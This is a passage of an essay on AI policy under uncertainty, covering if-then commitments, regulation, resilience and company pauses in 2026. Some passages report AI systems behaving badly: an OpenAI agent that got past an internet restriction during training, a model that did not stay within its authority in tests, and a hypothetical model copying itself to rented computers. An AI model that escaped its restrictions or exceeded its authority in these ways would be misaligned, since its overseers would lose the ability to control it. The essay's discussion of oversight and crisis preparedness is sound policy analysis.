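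Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure. A good safety record can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before the launch that destroyed it.

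Casper and his co-authors compare calls for more proof with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. They also note that five of the Stanford-led article's 17 authors held company positions that the article did not disclose. The omission is a reason to read the article carefully, but doesn't refute its argument. The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks. When a doctor urged Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without better evidence, large studies had already linked cigarettes to lung cancer, whereas there is no comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

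Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Weak evidence can justify delaying a ban on some kind of model, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents all produce evidence. They list 15 such measures and found that the United States had only one in February 2025, a government AI institute. They doubt that companies will do enough of this voluntarily, because lawyers often advise firms not to write down dangers that an opponent could later cite in court.

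The incidents of 2026 support this argument. Anthropic's earliest breach and the Medicare breach both took months to come to light. A duty to monitor tests and report incidents promptly would probably have revealed them sooner, without restricting what developers could build.

Governments face what the 2025 International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". Early action may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but a government that waits for conclusive evidence may be unprepared if AI suddenly improves. Process rules ease the dilemma because they waste little if the danger turns out to be small. Officials will still have to decide eventually whether the evidence justifies a limit.

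The two sides have moved closer together. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and his co-authors argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence.

### What acting early can cost

Sarma and colleagues consider the case for acting early under two timelines. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the testers and monitoring systems funded in the 2020s will still have been useful, so the cost of preparing too soon looks small.

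Badly designed rules can entrench large companies, because start-ups find it harder to pay for compliance. A rule that costs every developer $2 million a year would take 0.01 per cent of revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 20 per cent from one earning $10 million. Restrictions on open models can concentrate power in a few laboratories, and other rules can hamper the use of AI for defence. Rules may also discourage valuable research, and nobody can measure how much is lost.

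Sarma and colleagues also warn that the case for early action can justify almost any expense, since supporters of any safety measure can point to a possible catastrophe. They recommend measures that are useful in many futures. Hiring staff to test models and keeping records of incidents fit this standard much better than requiring every developer to get a licence before training a model.

Some critics also say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe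 made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

This is good evidence against the claim that public concern is fixed, so that people who worry more about one harm must worry less about another. It doesn't show how legislators divide their limited time or funders their limited money. But opponents of regulation use similar arguments against action on both kinds of harm. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a Stanford adviser, who opposed rules on AI discrimination because there had been no "massive evidence" of it.

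### Making society more resilient

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can rarely identify the risks of AI before companies deploy it, so they put resilience first. This means preparing to limit the damage from failures and attacks. They divide the measures into four groups:

- Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the knowledge that defences need, through research, transparency rules, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
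- Taking direct precautions, including early-warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- Spreading power over AI through competition, open models, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the first three groups to help however AI develops. If AI progress plateaued, for example, better cyber defences would still help protect a hospital from human criminals. They accept that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

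An open release of a model is difficult to reverse, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. A government can more easily reverse a competition policy or a merger of regulators. If it wants to keep its options open, it should be more cautious about open releases of the most capable models than about the other measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting how many organisations can build powerful AI. The necessary knowledge is already widespread and training costs are falling, so they expect enforcement to require increasingly intrusive surveillance. If everyone depended on a few models, one flaw could affect everyone, as when computer worms spread through the many machines running Windows in the 2000s. Nonproliferation would also leave only the staff of a few companies with the access needed for safety research. But they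 accept that it would look attractive, and perhaps necessary, if future AI were superintelligent, so their objection is most persuasive for AI that resembles earlier technologies.

### Building the state's capacity

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years and that it would eventually need some government oversight. They argue that governments cannot wait until the technology exists to start preparing, because agencies take years to recruit experts and set up secure testing.

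They recommend reporting duties, independent audits, whistleblower protection, better security at AI companies and more government testing. Some of this would take little effort. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden and later abandoned would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. They also recommend letting regulators update definitions such as "frontier model" without waiting for a new law, which would avoid the problem with SB 1047's cost limit.

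Winter and Bullock acknowledge that most of these measures would be redundant if AI plateaued and transformative systems were clearly not coming. They still think governments should spend almost without limit on these measures. In their view, a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost a thousand times over. For that to be true, success would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost, or $20 trillion for a $1 billion programme. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify any expense. Reporting rules and a few hundred testers are much easier to defend, because they cost so little that a much smaller benefit would justify them.

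The plan has a gap where a loss of control would be most dangerous. It does not recommend wider emergency powers because governments could abuse them, and it cites a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries against Anthropic. The fear is reasonable, but without wider powers an agency might detect an escaped system and have no authority to shut it down.

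Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, ask what would happen today if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers. Someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need legal power over the cloud provider. In a small pilot, they rated 13 government capabilities against many crisis scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitutes. Existing institutions also seemed less able to improvise a response to loss of control than to cyber or biological attacks. The researchers made the ratings themselves and assessed each capability at most twice, so these results are only illustrative.

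Britain's experience with Covid-19 supports planning for a range of crises. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not allow for a virus that spread widely through people without symptoms. Britain's national security risk assessment now leaves out new risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.4 per cent, which is about 1 in 3,000 a year if spread evenly, well above that minimum.

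A government with trained staff and good information still has to decide when to intervene. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the same proposal, called that decision the harder problem.

### Setting triggers in advance

One policy is the if-then commitment, a promise to adopt certain safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His example is a model that could guide someone without specialist training through making a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment might take effect if a person with a college education, $50,000 and six months would have a better than 10 per cent chance of success with the model's help. The developer would then have to prevent users from getting such advice and protect the model from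 theft before deploying or even storing it.

Nobody can safely run that experiment in full, so testers use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks is probably far from the trigger, but one that passes may or may not be close to it, so the developer then has to run harder tests or start adding safeguards.

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can accept the same commitment to adopt safeguards if tests show it has reached a specified capability. Those who expect that capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while sceptics expect to fund only the tests and will be right if AI plateaus below that level.

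The trigger has to go off early enough for developers to prepare. Suppose a system becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 30 days, and the safeguards take a year to build. If the length of tasks that systems can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in that year, so the trigger should be set at three days. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger can be set at nine days. A wrong estimate of the growth rate could therefore make the trigger go off too late to be useful or cause an expensive false alarm.

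Sarma and colleagues also recommend triggers, but theirs would prompt a new assessment instead of a fixed response. Their examples include an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks and the automation of more than half of AI research. They note that AI systems have already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy.

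*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, treats the same history as a failure. It describes commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI appeared deceptive, and argues that companies should pause because models have since met or nearly met such conditions. But nobody made those promises, and "appears deceptive" is too vague to serve as a trigger. Some of the milestones that governments ignored also proved harmless, such as an AI passing a law exam, which does not threaten anyone's control over it.

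Reassessment avoids applying an outdated response, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure do nothing. Fixed responses are better when the remedy is clear, such as stopping a test when an agent reaches the internet without permission.

### Prohibition until scientists agree on safety

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

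The statement's proposed ban would leave today's AI products alone, but if AI progress plateaus, it could still block useful systems that would never have become superintelligent. Nobody can say in advance which training run would produce a superintelligent system, so regulators would have to stop some work well before that point. The wider the safety margin, the more the ban would resemble the burdensome restrictions in the earlier decision example.

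The condition for lifting the ban could also be very hard to meet. Researchers cannot yet certify that a large model is safe, and forecasters' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude. Supporters can reply that developers shouldn't build a system while experts disagree this much about whether it could kill everyone. Critics can object that this disagreement could keep the ban in place for decades and deny people the medical benefits Bostrom hopes for.

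Winter and Bullock think an international ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe, and that restrictions in democracies would leave the research to authoritarian states. A serious accident could improve the ban's chances. The concern about authoritarian states is a reason to insist on a treaty with inspections, but governments are far from agreeing to one. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

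### What companies did when they reached their triggers

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both had policies that could require them to stop work. Karnofsky reports that OpenAI graded dangerous capabilities from "low" to "critical" and said it would keep developing a model only if the model scored "high" or below with safeguards in place. Anthropic promised to pause development or deployment if its safeguards were not ready.

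Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had suggested a similar escape clause for when a developer without such commitments was close to overtaking one that had made them. Mengesha notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that Anthropic had already allowed for weaker safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them.

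A company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, so it might promise to pause only if all its rivals do. That promise is weakest when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If six companies made this promise and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all six would pause is about 53 per cent.

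An OpenAI model reached the company's highest cyber threshold a few months later. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking ability, and it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stronger controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level. It began releasing the model two days later but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

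The threshold therefore led to tighter controls and a partial pause, but it did not stop the model's release. Releasing it may be consistent with the 2024 policy, under which OpenAI judged a model with its safeguards in place. But OpenAI decided for itself whether those safeguards were good enough. It had also revised the policy in 2025 to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

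The clearest pauses followed incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). About five months earlier, it had given up its general promise to pause.

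On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests. By December, AISI was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

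These decisions show that companies will sometimes accept delays despite competition, at least when an incident is recent and they have a specific fault to repair. The decisions provide little evidence that a company would stop for years because its models had become too capable. Competition can also encourage precautions that require little sacrifice. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the offer, according to ANI.

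### Laws and the White House accord

Laws can apply the same rules to competing companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require leading developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. SB 53 also protects employees who report such risks, but Winter and Bullock point out that it covers only those whose jobs involve assessing or managing them. Neither law sets a level of capability at which development must stop. Illinois has an audit law. Winter and Bullock see audits as the natural next step after transparency, because an outsider can check whether a company follows its published policy.

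Governments can delay legal duties too. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The US Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill in 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state laws.

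On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It could still produce useful evidence if the auditors are independent and publish what they find.

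Mengesha proposes a way to make promises harder to break. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans with a public authority, stating what would trigger action and what they would do. Companies could also deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met. This would weaken the incentive to abandon a promise under competitive pressure, provided the deposit was large compared with the profit from carrying on. A company could still dispute that it had reached the trigger, so the authority would need testers with enough access to the company's models to judge whether it had.
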